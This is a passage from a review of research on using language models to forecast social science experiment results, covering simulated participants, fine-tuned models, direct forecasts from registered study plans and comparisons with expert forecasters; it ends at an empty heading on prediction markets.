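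So nearly all of the model's practical value for effect sizes depends on the correction factor of 0.56, which the team estimated and scored on the same archive. This is a minor problem within the archive, because one number fitted to more than 400 effects can't overfit by much, but a larger one for anyone applying 0.56 to a different kind of study. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier simulations and reports overestimates ranging from 2 to 10 times the real effect. After multiplying by 0.56, a tenfold overestimate would still be more than five times the real effect.

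It isn't clear why the simulated effects are so large. One possible reason is that real participants skim, get distracted and forget the message before they reach the question, while a model processes every word of a short prompt. Simulated people also tend to give more uniform answers than real ones, which can inflate effects further when researchers report them in standard deviations (SD). A shift of 4 points is 0.20 SD if answers have an SD of 20, but 0.50 SD if the simulated answers have an SD of only 8. The preprint avoids this distortion by reporting its errors in percentage points.

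The correction is close to the halving that Vivalt suggests for human forecasts, and the inflated effects in published papers may help explain both.

### Newer and open models

GPT-4 is more than three years old. Ashokkumar and colleagues report in *Nature* that correlations also stay high with prominent open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. This matters partly because, as Bickley points out, a company can change or retire its model without notice, after which nobody can repeat the predictions. The public demonstration that Hewitt and colleagues host already runs on GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model than the one they tested.

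In two other tests of simulated participants, direction was also easier to predict than size. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues simulated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects. The effect sizes were distorted, and the simulations were much less successful on interactions. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, studied one well-known survey experiment on how accurate people think information is. They turned each real participant's record into a prompt, asked several off-the-shelf models for a single rating from 0 to 10, and ran the same statistical analysis on the human and simulated answers. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the effect sizes and the patterns of who responded most varied from model to model. A correction factor for one model may therefore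 be wrong for another, even on the same experiment.

A more capable model isn't necessarily better at simulating participants. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word, then train it further to follow instructions, reason in steps and be a helpful assistant. Binz and colleagues compared base models with their further-trained versions in three families of open models, Qwen3, OLMo and Llama. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, the base models predicted participants' answers better in every family and at every size, and the further training worsened predictions most in reasoning models. The researchers measured how much probability each model gave to the answers people chose, which isn't the same as accuracy about treatment effects, so the result doesn't prove that a newer assistant would score below GPT-4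 on the 70 experiments. It does suggest that general progress in AI won't automatically improve this method.

### Training on past participants

Models can also be trained further to answer more like participants. Kolluri and colleagues built a dataset called SocSci210 from 210 experiments in Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, an American programme that runs researchers' survey experiments on representative samples. The dataset holds 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people, each linked to the person's demographic profile, the text they saw and the question. An AI agent converted the original files into this format.

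The researchers trained two small open models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on 170 of the studies and tested them on the other 40. One kind of training taught the model to produce the answer each person had given. Another gave it pairs of answers to the same question from people with different profiles, and taught it to prefer the answer from the person whose profile was in the prompt.

Their main measure is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real answers in each condition, with every response scale converted to run from 0 to 1. This is the average distance the predicted answers would have to move for their distribution to match the real one. They also measured accuracy for individuals, which is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the scale.

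| Forecast for the 40 unseen studies | Distance from the real distribution (lower is better) | Accuracy for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing across the scale | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no extra training | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on pairs of answers | 0.181 | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on people's answers | 0.151 | 69.5% |
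| Resampling the real participants | 0.125 | not applicable |

Before training, Qwen was no closer to the real distribution than uniform guessing. Training on people's answers cut the distance by 26%, though the abstract of the conference version by Kolluri and colleagues gives 36%. The last row shows the distance that arises by chance between the real sample and a random resample of it, which is a practical limit on how close a model can get. GPT-4o closes a bit more than a third of the gap between uniform guessing and that limit, and the trained model closes two thirds.

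The same training made predictions for individuals less accurate, which can happen when a model learns to reproduce the spread of people's answers. Suppose a third of people with the same profile answer 3, a third answer 4 and a third answer 5. Always predicting 4 misses by 0.67 points on average, while predicting 3, 4 and 5 equally often, without knowing who gives which answer, misses by 0.89.

Neither measure is a treatment effect. A distance of 0.151 is about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.7, an effect of 0.20 SD is only about 0.34 points. The model can still predict the effect correctly if its error is the same in both conditions, but the distance score doesn't show whether it is.

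The same doubt applies to the most impressive result. When Kolluri and colleagues trained LLaMA3-8B on three quarters of the conditions and tested it on the rest, the distance fell by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063, which is better than the resampling limit of 0.090 for those tests. They suggest that the model can already predict how a change of message shifts answers and mostly needs to learn the baseline. But a forecaster who had seen the other conditions could assume that a new message has no effect and copy their distribution of answers. If the effect were 0.34 points on a seven-point scale, that forecaster would miss by about 0.06, apart from sampling noise. The model could therefore have reached its score with or without any ability to predict treatment effects.

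A researcher could also train a model on a small pilot. After training on data from 10% of the participants in a set of studies, the version that learned from pairs predicted the other participants' answers with 75% accuracy, up from 71%. More data added little, but Kolluri and colleagues think larger models might make better use of it.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested whether fine-tuned models could predict the size of treatment effects in randomised trials that had verified what people did, including trials in Sweden and Ghana. It concluded that the simulated participants didn't supply this information. GPT-4o did reproduce the published Swedish estimate, and Qwen3 32B agreed fully with the Ghanaian results, but both models may have seen the published papers. The human estimates were also imprecise, so the comparison couldn't distinguish a model that had recovered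 an effect from one that had produced a weaker version of it. The paper proposes registering synthetic predictions before a trial begins, using models whose training data are known.

The contrast between these two studies fits Li's finding that lifelike answers are poor evidence of accurate effects. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, makes a related distinction between forecasting and measurement. Recht considers language models excellent at prediction but is baffled that anyone treats simulated respondents as a measurement of real opinion.

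### Simulating groups that deliberate

In all of these experiments, people answer alone. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 30 November 2026) tests a harder case, in which people discuss a decision before making it. It uses three foreign-policy tasks that Kertzer and colleagues published in 2022, with 760 people deciding alone, 406 groups of peers and 365 groups in which advisers counselled a leader. More than 3,200 people took part in the groups.

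In the first task, participants choose how to respond to an epidemic, and the options describe either lives saved or lives lost. People usually take more risks when the options describe losses, as prospect theory predicts. In the second, participants judge whether the other side in a military incident acted on purpose, and the number of deaths varies. In the third, the same proposal is attributed to different authors, to test whether people rate it lower when it comes from an adversary.

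For each real participant, the researchers created a GPT-4o agent with a profile from that study's survey data. In each round, every agent in a group saw the same chat history and decided whether to post a message or pass. New messages appeared in the next round. When the discussion ended, each agent privately recorded a decision and a reason. The researchers used the median answer as the decision of a peer group and the leader's answer as the decision of an advised group.

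Zhu and colleagues then compared the human and simulated treatment effects in two ways. The looser test was whether the two effects had the same sign. For the stricter test, they used 95% confidence intervals to classify each effect as clearly positive, clearly negative or neither, and checked whether the two classifications matched.

| Task | Deciding alone | Leader with advisers | Peer group |
|---|---|---|---|
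| Lives saved or lost | Same class | Same class | Same class |
| Was the incident deliberate? | Same class | Same class | Clear effect in people, none in the simulation |
| Who wrote the proposal? | Same class (no clear effect) | No clear effect in people, clear negative effect in the simulation | Same class |

Among the six group comparisons, the signs agreed in five and the classes in four. With so small a sample, someone tossing a coin for each sign would get at least five right 11% of the time. Kertzer and colleagues had also found that neither discussion among peers nor advice significantly weakened the biases that individuals showed, so a simple forecast that groups would behave like individuals would probably have done about as well as the simulation.

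The tasks are also famous, and Kertzer and colleagues' results appeared well before GPT-4o did, so the model could have learned from many sources that a loss frame makes people take more risks. Zhu and colleagues chose these experiments because earlier work had found stable results across countries. That makes the experiments a good benchmark for whether a simulation can reproduce known effects, but a weaker test of whether it can forecast unknown ones.

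Without the profiles, GPT-4o's answers showed a clear effect of who wrote the proposal, which real individuals' answers did not, and adding the profiles removed this false effect. On the epidemic task, simulated members of groups with a leader disagreed slightly more than real ones (a variance of 0.178 against 0.142), but on the other two tasks they agreed more than real ones.

Zhu and colleagues also asked whether the simulated answers add anything once a researcher has some human data. They used prediction-powered inference, a method that corrects a large set of machine predictions with a small set of real observations:

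corrected effect = simulated effect for everyone + (human effect − simulated effect) in the small sample

Suppose the simulation gives an effect of 0.30 for everyone. In a small sample of people, the real effect is 0.14 and the simulated effect for those same people is 0.28. The simulation is 0.14 too high in the sample, so the corrected effect is 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16. This equals the human estimate of 0.14 plus 0.02, the difference between the simulated effects for everyone and for the sample. The method can also multiply the 0.02 by a weight between 0 and 1, which is low when the simulation adds little information. With a weight of 0.12, the corrected effect would be 0.142, almost the same as the human estimate alone.

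The weights from Zhu and colleagues' data were about 0.11 to 0.12. In the experiments on individuals, a random quarter of the human data alone gave an average error of 0.086. Adding the simulation with these weights lowered the error to 0.085, while adding it at full weight raised the error to 0.100.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether simulated answers, which cover everyone, can correct a human sample that is skewed, for instance towards one party or age group. They skewed the sample in 16 ways and drew 120,000 samples in all. The average error was higher with the simulation than without it for every task and every sample size. The adjustment moved the estimate in the right direction in 54% of samples, only slightly more often than chance, and sometimes moved it too far. It reduced the error in 41%. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulated groups to choose which treatments to test on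 people. Once a researcher has a human sample, even a small and skewed one, these results favour relying on it alone.

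## Forecasts written directly from study plans

Direct forecasts do not use simulated participants. Vivalt tested such forecasts from three OpenAI models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) and three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5) on economics trials whose results came out in 2026.

### From study plan to question

The plans came from the American Economic Association's registry and the Open Science Framework, a general archive where researchers file their designs. Of the 36 papers in the full sample, 16 had a public analysis plan, 17 had only a registry entry and three had filed on the Open Science Framework. Vivalt prepared the questions from these documents alone. Each question names an outcome, the groups to compare and the unit for the answer. Vivalt then looked for the matching estimate in the paper.

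About one question in ten, 1,459 of 14,103, met the criteria. A question qualified if its paper was first released after the model's cutoff and gave an estimate that closely matched the registered outcome and that Vivalt could convert to SD units. A whole paper was excluded if even one of its results had been disclosed early. One trial of mentoring for childbirth providers was excluded because a preprint had reported one of its treatments, although nobody had reported the other. Another was excluded because an author had described a finding to the media without mentioning the experiment. Three more papers passed the screening but had no usable questions.

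Because the models have different cutoffs, Vivalt scored them on three overlapping samples of papers, released from January, February and May 2026 onwards. Vivalt could score GPT-6 Astra, whose cutoff is 30 April, only on the last sample, which has 862 questions from 21 papers. The table gives mean squared errors in SD units, weighting every paper equally.

| Forecaster | From January (36 papers) | From February (32 papers) | From May (21 papers) |
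|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.074 | 0.047 | 0.035 |
| Always zero | 0.086 | 0.054 | 0.040 |

### How accurate the forecasts were

GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD and its average error was 0.098 SD. Its mean squared error was 0.021, about 39% lower than the error from always predicting the average effect in the other papers and about 47% lower than the error from always predicting zero.

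Part of the remaining error is sampling noise in the trials, which no forecaster could have predicted. For the 19 papers with usable standard errors, Astra's mean squared error was 0.024 before Vivalt subtracted this noise and 0.015 afterwards. Noise adds the same amount to every forecaster's error, so the same subtraction lowers the errors of the two baselines on those papers from 0.041 and 0.047 to about 0.033 and 0.039. After the subtraction, Astra's error was 54% to 61% lower than the baselines'.

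A low absolute error was easier to achieve on the May sample than on the others because its effects were smaller. Always predicting zero gave an error of 0.040 on the May papers, against 0.086 on the January ones. GPT-5.5 also had a lower error on the May papers, but it beat the average-effect baseline by only 33% on them, compared with 56% on the January papers. The newest model's very low error on the newest papers therefore partly reflects which trials happened to report in those months.

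Vivalt also compared the models with meta-analyses, the tougher baseline, but on different studies. In an older collection of 47 combinations of intervention and outcome, Vivalt predicted each study from the others on the same subject. Vivalt rescaled the old effects to the size of the May ones and found a mean squared error of 0.035, compared with 0.021 for Astra. With so few papers, a gap that large could still arise by chance (p = 0.12). Adjusting for features of each study might improve a meta-analysis, but Vivalt estimates that the adjustment would have to explain about 40% of the real variation between studies to match Astra. In the older data, the single most useful feature explained about 20% on average.

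The largest improvement was from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, which had about a fifth less error on each sample. The Anthropic models did about as well as GPT-5.5, and Astra did only slightly better. When Vivalt sent Claude Fable 5 identical requests a second time, its error on the February papers fell from 0.032 to 0.030, a bigger difference than most of the gaps between the newer models. GPT-5.1 has the oldest cutoff, September 2024, so its weaker results may be due to missing recent information as well as weaker reasoning. Two alternative prompts, one asking the model to start from similar past studies and the other to weigh several scenarios, didn't improve accuracy consistently.

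### Choosing a sample size with a forecast

Researchers choosing a sample size usually have to guess the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, a trial with two equal groups needs about

people per group = 15.7 / d²

A forecast of 0.10 SD therefore leads to a planned trial with 1,570 people per group. If the forecast is wrong by Astra's median error, the true effect is either 0.047 or 0.153 SD. Detecting the larger effect would have required only about 670 people per group, while detecting the smaller one would require about 7,100. The planned trial would have a 26% chance of detecting the smaller effect. Half of the forecasts miss by more than the median error, although some of each miss is noise in the published result.

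Planning for a range of effects is therefore better than planning for the average forecast. Suppose effects of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 SD are equally likely. With 1,570 people per group, the chances of detecting them are 29%, 80% and 99%, an average of 69%. Raising the average to 80% takes about 2,700 people per group.

The usual alternative to a forecast is a small pilot. In SD units, a pilot with n people per group estimates the effect with an average squared error of 2/n. This equals Astra's noise-adjusted error of 0.015 when n is about 133, so a free forecast is roughly as accurate as a pilot of 266 people. That is an average over very different trials. The forecast matches a larger pilot for a typical question and a much smaller one for the worst questions. Small pilots can also be badly wrong. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* used a fifth of the villages in a Ghanaian vaccination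 trial as a pilot and estimated the effect of a large cash payment at −6.9 percentage points. In the villages kept for testing, the effect was +11.2 points.

### Uncertainty and scale

The models' 80% intervals, which ran from the 10th to the 90th percentile, were mostly about right. For five of the six models, they contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of results. GPT-5.1's intervals contained only 65.3%, the only shortfall too large to attribute to chance.

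Forecasts with wider intervals also tended to have larger errors, so interval width can help readers judge which forecasts to trust. It can also help researchers decide which trials to run, since a trial adds most where the forecast is uncertain and the answer would change a decision. But the intervals cover reported results, which vary more in small trials. A model may therefore give a wider interval for a trial with 200 participants than for one with 20,000, even if the intervention's true effect is no harder to predict.

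The same problem affects anyone looking for interventions that might work very well. Vivalt ranked the questions by average forecast and again by the forecast's 90th percentile. Switching to the second ranking replaced 21% to 40% of the top tenth. Some of the new entries would be promising long shots, and others would be small trials whose results are likely to be far from the truth in either direction.

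To check whether forecasts are too large, Vivalt fitted a straight line through forecasts and results. On the May papers, the slope was 0.86 for both Claude Opus 4.8 and Astra, and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5. A slope of 0.86 means that when Astra forecast one effect to be 0.10 SD larger than another, the results differed by 0.086 SD on average. The best multiplier for Astra's forecasts would therefore be close to 0.86, compared with 0.56 for GPT-4's simulated participants and about a half for human forecasters on the prediction platform.

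Because the slope is so near 1, shrinking Astra's forecasts would barely improve them. If the line passes through zero and every question counts equally, the published errors imply that multiplying the forecasts by 0.86 would cut their mean squared error by less than 2%. Under the same assumptions, they also imply that the typical forecast was about 0.11 SD from zero, compared with about 0.16 SD for the typical result. Good forecasts should be smaller than results on average, because results contain noise and surprises that a forecast can't include. The implied correlation between forecasts and results is roughly 0.6, again before any correction for noise. That is lower than the 0.85 from the 70 survey experiments, but the two figures come from very different collections of studies.

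### Weak points in the test

Vivalt screened for leakage in three steps. The initial search kept only papers released after the cutoff. A further search looked for individual results in companion papers, seminar abstracts, authors' web pages and news stories. Vivalt also prompted each model to report any result it recalled. The models reported none for the papers that passed the earlier screens. They recognised results from papers Vivalt had excluded for early disclosure, so this check works at least some of the time. It probably can't detect a partial memory that shifts a forecast if the model doesn't recall where the memory came from.

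Removing the most accurate forecasts is a better check, because leaked results should produce unusually small errors. Vivalt removed each model's best-forecast papers one by one, up to half of the sample, and recalculated the average-effect baseline on the rest. The models still did better than the baseline. The test is severe because the models had presumably forecast most of the removed papers well without leaked results.

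The plans themselves could also reveal results, because researchers can revise them late. For the pricing trial, Vivalt used a version of the registry entry from June 2026, nearly six years after the trial was first registered. A plan for a trial of AI tutoring is dated 13 May 2026 and included tables showing how much pupils had used the tutor. Vivalt removed those tables before writing the questions, but can't rule out that some researchers changed a plan after seeing results. Other plans reported pilot findings. Excluding the papers with pilot findings, removed statistics or made-up example results leaves 16 of the 21 May papers. On those 16, Astra's error rises to 0.025 and the baseline's rises to 0.042, so Astra's advantage stays at about 40%.

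The effective sample is much smaller than 862 questions because two papers, on newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and admissions to nursing homes, supply 594 of them. Weighting papers equally keeps those two from dominating the score, but four papers with one question each then make up almost a fifth of it. When Vivalt weighted questions equally, Astra's advantage over both baselines was about 36%.

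A few papers also account for much of the error. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021 across all 21 papers, and leaving out one paper at a time moved it between 0.018 and 0.022. For it to fall to 0.018, the omitted paper must have had a squared error of nearly 0.09, about a fifth of the total. The median error of 0.053 SD would mislead a researcher whose trial resembles the one in that paper.

Selection is harder to test. Trials whose results can't be standardised or matched to the plan never enter the sample, and those that do are unusually well documented. Vivalt found that models generally forecast a study better when its plan was longer, after allowing for the type of registration, although the strength of this link varied between models. Longer plans may help because they state exactly what the researchers will do and measure. If so, researchers could get better forecasts by writing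 fuller plans. But careful teams may write longer plans and also run larger, more predictable trials, in which case adding detail to a plan would not improve the forecast. An easy test would be to shorten the same plans and see whether the forecasts get worse.

Vivalt also had no human forecasts for these questions. The comparison with the baselines shows that the models have some skill at predicting the results of economics trials, but not whether they predict them better than economists do.

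### The 276 published field experiments

An earlier study using the direct method covers more experiments and uses a simpler score. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu began with 6,544 papers published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024, and kept 276 field experiments (an earlier version had 319). Claude 3 Opus extracted each experiment's setting and conclusions from the paper, then wrote two false versions of each conclusion, one with the direction reversed and one stating no relationship. If the real conclusion was that housing vouchers reduce employment, the false ones were that vouchers increase it and that the two are unrelated. GPT-4o, a different company's model, then read the setting and picked one of the three conclusions.

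GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time when the prompt told it to think through the deciding factors first, and 75% of the time without that instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 68% and 61%. Random guessing would score 33%, but that baseline is too easy to beat. Journals seldom publish papers whose main finding is "no relationship", so a forecaster can often ignore that option and choose between two directions, one of which is usually the more natural hypothesis.

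The model's errors were also very consistent. Chen, Hu and Lu asked the model each question 20 times. It was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18%. Asking again does not reveal a mistake, and averaging the answers does little to correct it. In Vivalt's test, repeated forecasts also had an average correlation of 97% with each other, far higher than the correlation between forecasts and results. Chen, Hu and Lu link the failures to subjects such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but their statistical models based on each conclusion's subject and tone explain at most 8% of the variation in accuracy.

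This study is weaker evidence than Vivalt's because the model could have read most of the papers it covers during training, though it covers more than seven times as many as the 36 from 2026. To test whether the model was recalling results, Chen, Hu and Lu compared accuracy by year and found it highest for papers from 2024, after GPT-4o's training cutoff of October 2023. But economists usually circulate a paper for years before a journal publishes it, so many of the 2024 papers were probably public as drafts before the cutoff.

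The descriptions also came from finished papers, whose authors knew the results when they decided which background to mention and which outcomes to feature. Chen, Hu and Lu checked by hand that the summaries didn't state the conclusions, but the summaries may still reflect those choices. A registered plan also lists the outcomes that later showed no effect. The score measures only whether the predicted direction is right. Chen, Hu and Lu removed numbers from 86 conclusions, so a claim that training raises income by 30% became a claim that it raises income.

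### Why direct forecasts exaggerate less

Simulated participants tend to greatly overstate effects, while the recent direct forecasts overstated them only slightly. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), simulated people given only a demographic profile overstated the effects in five studies by a median factor of 8.2. Adding material from interviews and surveys with the real people lowered the factor to 4.9. The simulated and real effects still had a correlation of about 0.9, so the simulations ranked the studies well by effect size.

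Part of the exaggeration comes from dividing by the small standard deviation of simulated answers. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated answers with the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and found that the simulated standard deviation was only 23% or 24% of the real one. At 24%, a simulation that exactly matched the real difference between groups in points would still overstate the effect in standard deviations by a factor of about four.

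A direct forecast avoids this problem. In Vivalt's test, the model predicts the effect in the study's own units, such as percentage points, and converting it to SD units doesn't depend on how much simulated participants vary.

But the small spread can't fully explain this, because simulations also exaggerate effects in raw units. The factor of 0.56 for the 70 survey experiments applies to percentage points. In the Swedish vaccination trial in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 points. Four models trained on related trials and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

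Another possible cause is that a simulated participant sees only one version of the experiment. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) argues that prompts which hide the design are ambiguous. If a prompt changes the price of a drink from $2 to $5, the model may also imagine a fancier shop or a better drink, so the difference between its answers may not be due to price alone. Randomisation prevents such differences between groups of real participants. The paper found that simulations became more accurate when the prompt explained the randomisation. A direct forecast always has this advantage because the study plan describes all the groups and says that participants are assigned to them at random.

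A model that reads the whole plan can also use what it knows about similar trials, most of which find small effects. When a model simulates a participant, it has to react to a message, and nothing in the task prompts it to consider that most messages hardly change anyone's mind. This is my interpretation of the difference, and these studies did not test it.

A model's forecasts can be far too large even when it is asked for them directly. The forecasts in *Automated Social Science* were 13.2 times too large on average, and still 5.3 times too large without the worst one. The model was predicting how other language models would behave in four invented scenarios, so it had no record of similar experiments to draw on. It was also much older than Astra.

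The age of the models complicates the comparison, since GPT-4 simulated the participants in the 70 survey experiments and Vivalt used models from two or three years later. However, newer models seem to make simulations worse. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, an open model with no special training missed the real effects by 0.80 SD on average, and three stronger frontier models missed by between 1.25 and 3.90 SD. In one of the studies, every person the frontier models simulated within a group gave the same answer. In Vivalt's test, the newer models were at least as accurate as the oldest one, and their average errors were a small fraction of the simulation errors. The experiments differ, so the size of the gap means little, but the opposite trends suggest that the method matters as well as the model.

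The cleanest way to measure how much of the difference comes from the way of asking would be to ask the same model the same questions, once as an observer of the experiment and once as a participant in it. *Simulating Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2024) tried this early on, but on only 15 papers from management and information-systems journals. A new test could use Astra and the 21 May papers.

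## Models and human forecasters on the same studies

Vivalt had no human forecasters but cites a July 2026 report in which the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. Models that do well on those questions may not do well at predicting treatment effects. Someone forecasting an election has polls, news and often a market price, while someone forecasting a new experiment usually has only the design and whatever they know about similar ones. Only a few studies have had models and people forecast the same experiments, and most of those used models released in 2023 or earlier.

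### Many interventions, one outcome

GPT-4's simulated participants predicted the results of the 70 survey experiments about as accurately as pooled forecasts from lay people. The 2024 preprint by Hewitt and colleagues also covered nine megastudies with 346 effects, according to the team's project page, *Prediction of Social Science Experimental Results Using Large Language Models*. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the measured effects in survey megastudies and 0.27 in field megastudies, which measure what people do in ordinary life. Experts had also forecast some of the megastudy effects, and on those the correlation was 0.37 for GPT-4 and 0.25 for the experts.

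The *Nature* version covers 15 megastudies and 606 effects. Ashokkumar and colleagues report that GPT-4's correlations on these were lower than on the 70 experiments and comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters, so GPT-4's lead in the preprint is now roughly a tie. The effects in one megastudy share an outcome, a sample and usually a control group, so 346 effects from nine studies contain much less information than 346 separate experiments would. Adding one or two studies can change which forecaster is ahead.

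Both scores are low, partly for reasons that would hold back any forecaster. Knowing which topics produce large effects helps across 70 different experiments, but not in a megastudy, where the forecaster has to distinguish between, for example, 20 similar messages. The correlation also falls when the true effects vary less, even if the errors stay the same size. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and the errors are unrelated to them and have a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation is only 0.37.

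Ranking the interventions is even harder because teams submit messages they expect to work, which keeps obviously weak ideas out of the experiment. Their choices already reflect common knowledge about what persuades people, so a forecaster has less to add.

Sampling noise also matters more when the true effects are close together. Suppose 30% of people get vaccinated, the true effects of the messages have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and 5,000 people receive each message. The measured vaccination rate for each message then has a standard error of about 0.65 points, which is larger than the spread of the true effects. Even predictions that matched every true effect exactly would have an expected correlation of only about 0.61 with the results. This noise probably explains part of the gap between field and survey megastudies, since effects on behaviour are often small. Another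 likely cause is that a simulated participant answers a survey question much as a real one does, but never has to notice a text message or find time for an appointment.

Forecasts that correlate only weakly with true effects can still be useful. If the true effects of 20 interventions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best one is on average 3.7 points above the mean. Choosing the intervention with the highest forecast gains an average of 1.4 points over a random choice if the correlation is 0.37, and 0.9 points if it is 0.25. Forecasts like these are more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for identifying the best intervention.

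### One study of anger at work

*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared two models with 119 researchers on one large experiment. It tested how people react to men and women who express anger at work. Independent teams wrote 27 versions, using videos, audio recordings, a graphic novel, written scenes and mock newspaper stories. Each of 7,665 participants from 23 countries saw someone respond to an incident with or without anger, and then rated that person's competence, warmth, dominance, assertiveness, status and loss of control. This gives 24 effects of anger, one for each combination of rating, gender of the person rated and gender of the participant.

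The 119 researchers had forecast these effects in an incentivised survey. Lippert and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the same forecasts 50 times each, and dropped seven unusable GPT-3.5 answers. Nobody had published the results, so the models can't have read them. In a later experiment, 223 people at the University of Auckland made forecasts on their own, then revised them using either a GPT-4 chatbot or internet searches. The errors below are average squared errors in SD units.

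| Forecasters | Correlation of the average forecast | Error of the average forecast | Mean error of single forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 researchers | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4, 50 answers | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5, 43 answers | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Auckland chatbot group, first forecasts | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| The same group after using the chatbot | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Auckland internet group, first forecasts | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
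| The same group after searching | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.48 |

GPT-4 and the researchers tied. The unaided chatbot group had the highest correlation, but the error of its average forecast was six times as large as the researchers'. Together, its members put the effects in nearly the right order but got the sizes badly wrong.

The last two columns show the effect of averaging. The mean squared error of single forecasts equals the squared error of their average plus the variance of the forecasts around that average. For the researchers, the error of 0.22 consists of 0.02 for the average and 0.20 of variance, so averaging removed about nine tenths of the error. For GPT-4, the error of 0.11 consists of 0.03 for the average and 0.08 of variance. More answers from GPT-4 would barely reduce the 0.03, because all its answers share that error. A single GPT-4 answer had a lower mean error than a single researcher's,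 mainly because a few researchers were very far off. The median error was 0.09 for both.

One study can show very little about who forecasts better in general. The participants' and targets' gender mattered less than expected, and Lippert and colleagues say the high correlations come largely from differences between the six ratings. The 24 effects are therefore closer to six effects measured four times each. The published 95% interval for GPT-4's correlation, 0.76 to 0.95, matches the standard formula for 24 independent effects. For six independent effects, the same formula gives 0.28 to 0.99.

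Many people could also guess that anger makes someone seem less warm and less in control, so ranking the ratings may not take much expertise. The experiment was mostly about gender bias, which was harder to predict. The researchers expected people to punish angry women and to see women as less competent, assertive and dominant than men, but these biases did not reliably appear. A high correlation across the 24 effects hardly reflects this mistake.

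In the chatbot experiment, the median error fell from 0.27 to 0.23 in the chatbot group and from 0.30 to 0.28 in the internet group. Only the chatbot group's improvement was statistically significant, but a direct comparison of the two improvements showed no clear difference (p = 0.11), so the study doesn't establish that the chatbot helped more than ordinary searching.

People with access to GPT-4 also did worse than GPT-4 alone, with a median error of 0.23 compared with the model's 0.09. Most of them would have done better by copying its answer. They probably stayed close to their first guesses, as people revising an estimate often do.

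### Picking the real abstract

In neuroscience, models beat experts by a much wider margin. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from 200 abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. For each abstract, a neuroscientist on the team wrote a second version with a substantially different result, changing as little else as possible while keeping it coherent. Test-takers have to pick the real version, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 171 experts answered about six items each and were right 63.4% of the time, while the 15 models averaged 81.4%. Among the fifth of experts who rated their own expertise highest on each item, accuracy was only slightly better, at 66.2%.

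Luo and colleagues measured each abstract's perplexity, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the words that come next. They counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, rather than asking the model a question. The method measures which result fits better with what the model has learned about how such abstracts continue.

This test differs from forecasting an experiment that nobody has run. The test-taker only has to recognise the real result from the two on the page, while a forecaster would have to think of the result and say how large it is. The real abstract also comes from a finished paper, so its background may hint at the result, as the summaries in Chen, Hu and Lu's test may have done.

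Awkward wording could also reveal which version was altered. Luo and colleagues checked for this by showing the models only the sentences that differed. Accuracy fell sharply, so the models must also be using the background and methods, as a forecaster should. But the check removes the background entirely, so it can't rule out clues there. A better test would use a study plan written before the experiment, or at least ask forecasters for the result before showing them any options.

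Simple memorisation is a less likely explanation. The models did no better on items from early 2023 than on later ones, and a standard check for memorised text found no sign of it. The team also reports that a model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers that did not overlap with BrainBench beat the human experts. However, models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones, which suggests that familiarity with the literature was enough to do well on the test, without much reasoning about experiments.

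On BrainBench, both people and models were more accurate when they were more confident. However, on *SciPredict*, a benchmark of natural science experiments from the AI company Scale, frontier models were about as accurate as human experts but poor at judging which of their own predictions were reliable. For a researcher deciding which experiments to skip, knowing which predictions are reliable matters as much as knowing the average accuracy.

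### Language models against prediction markets

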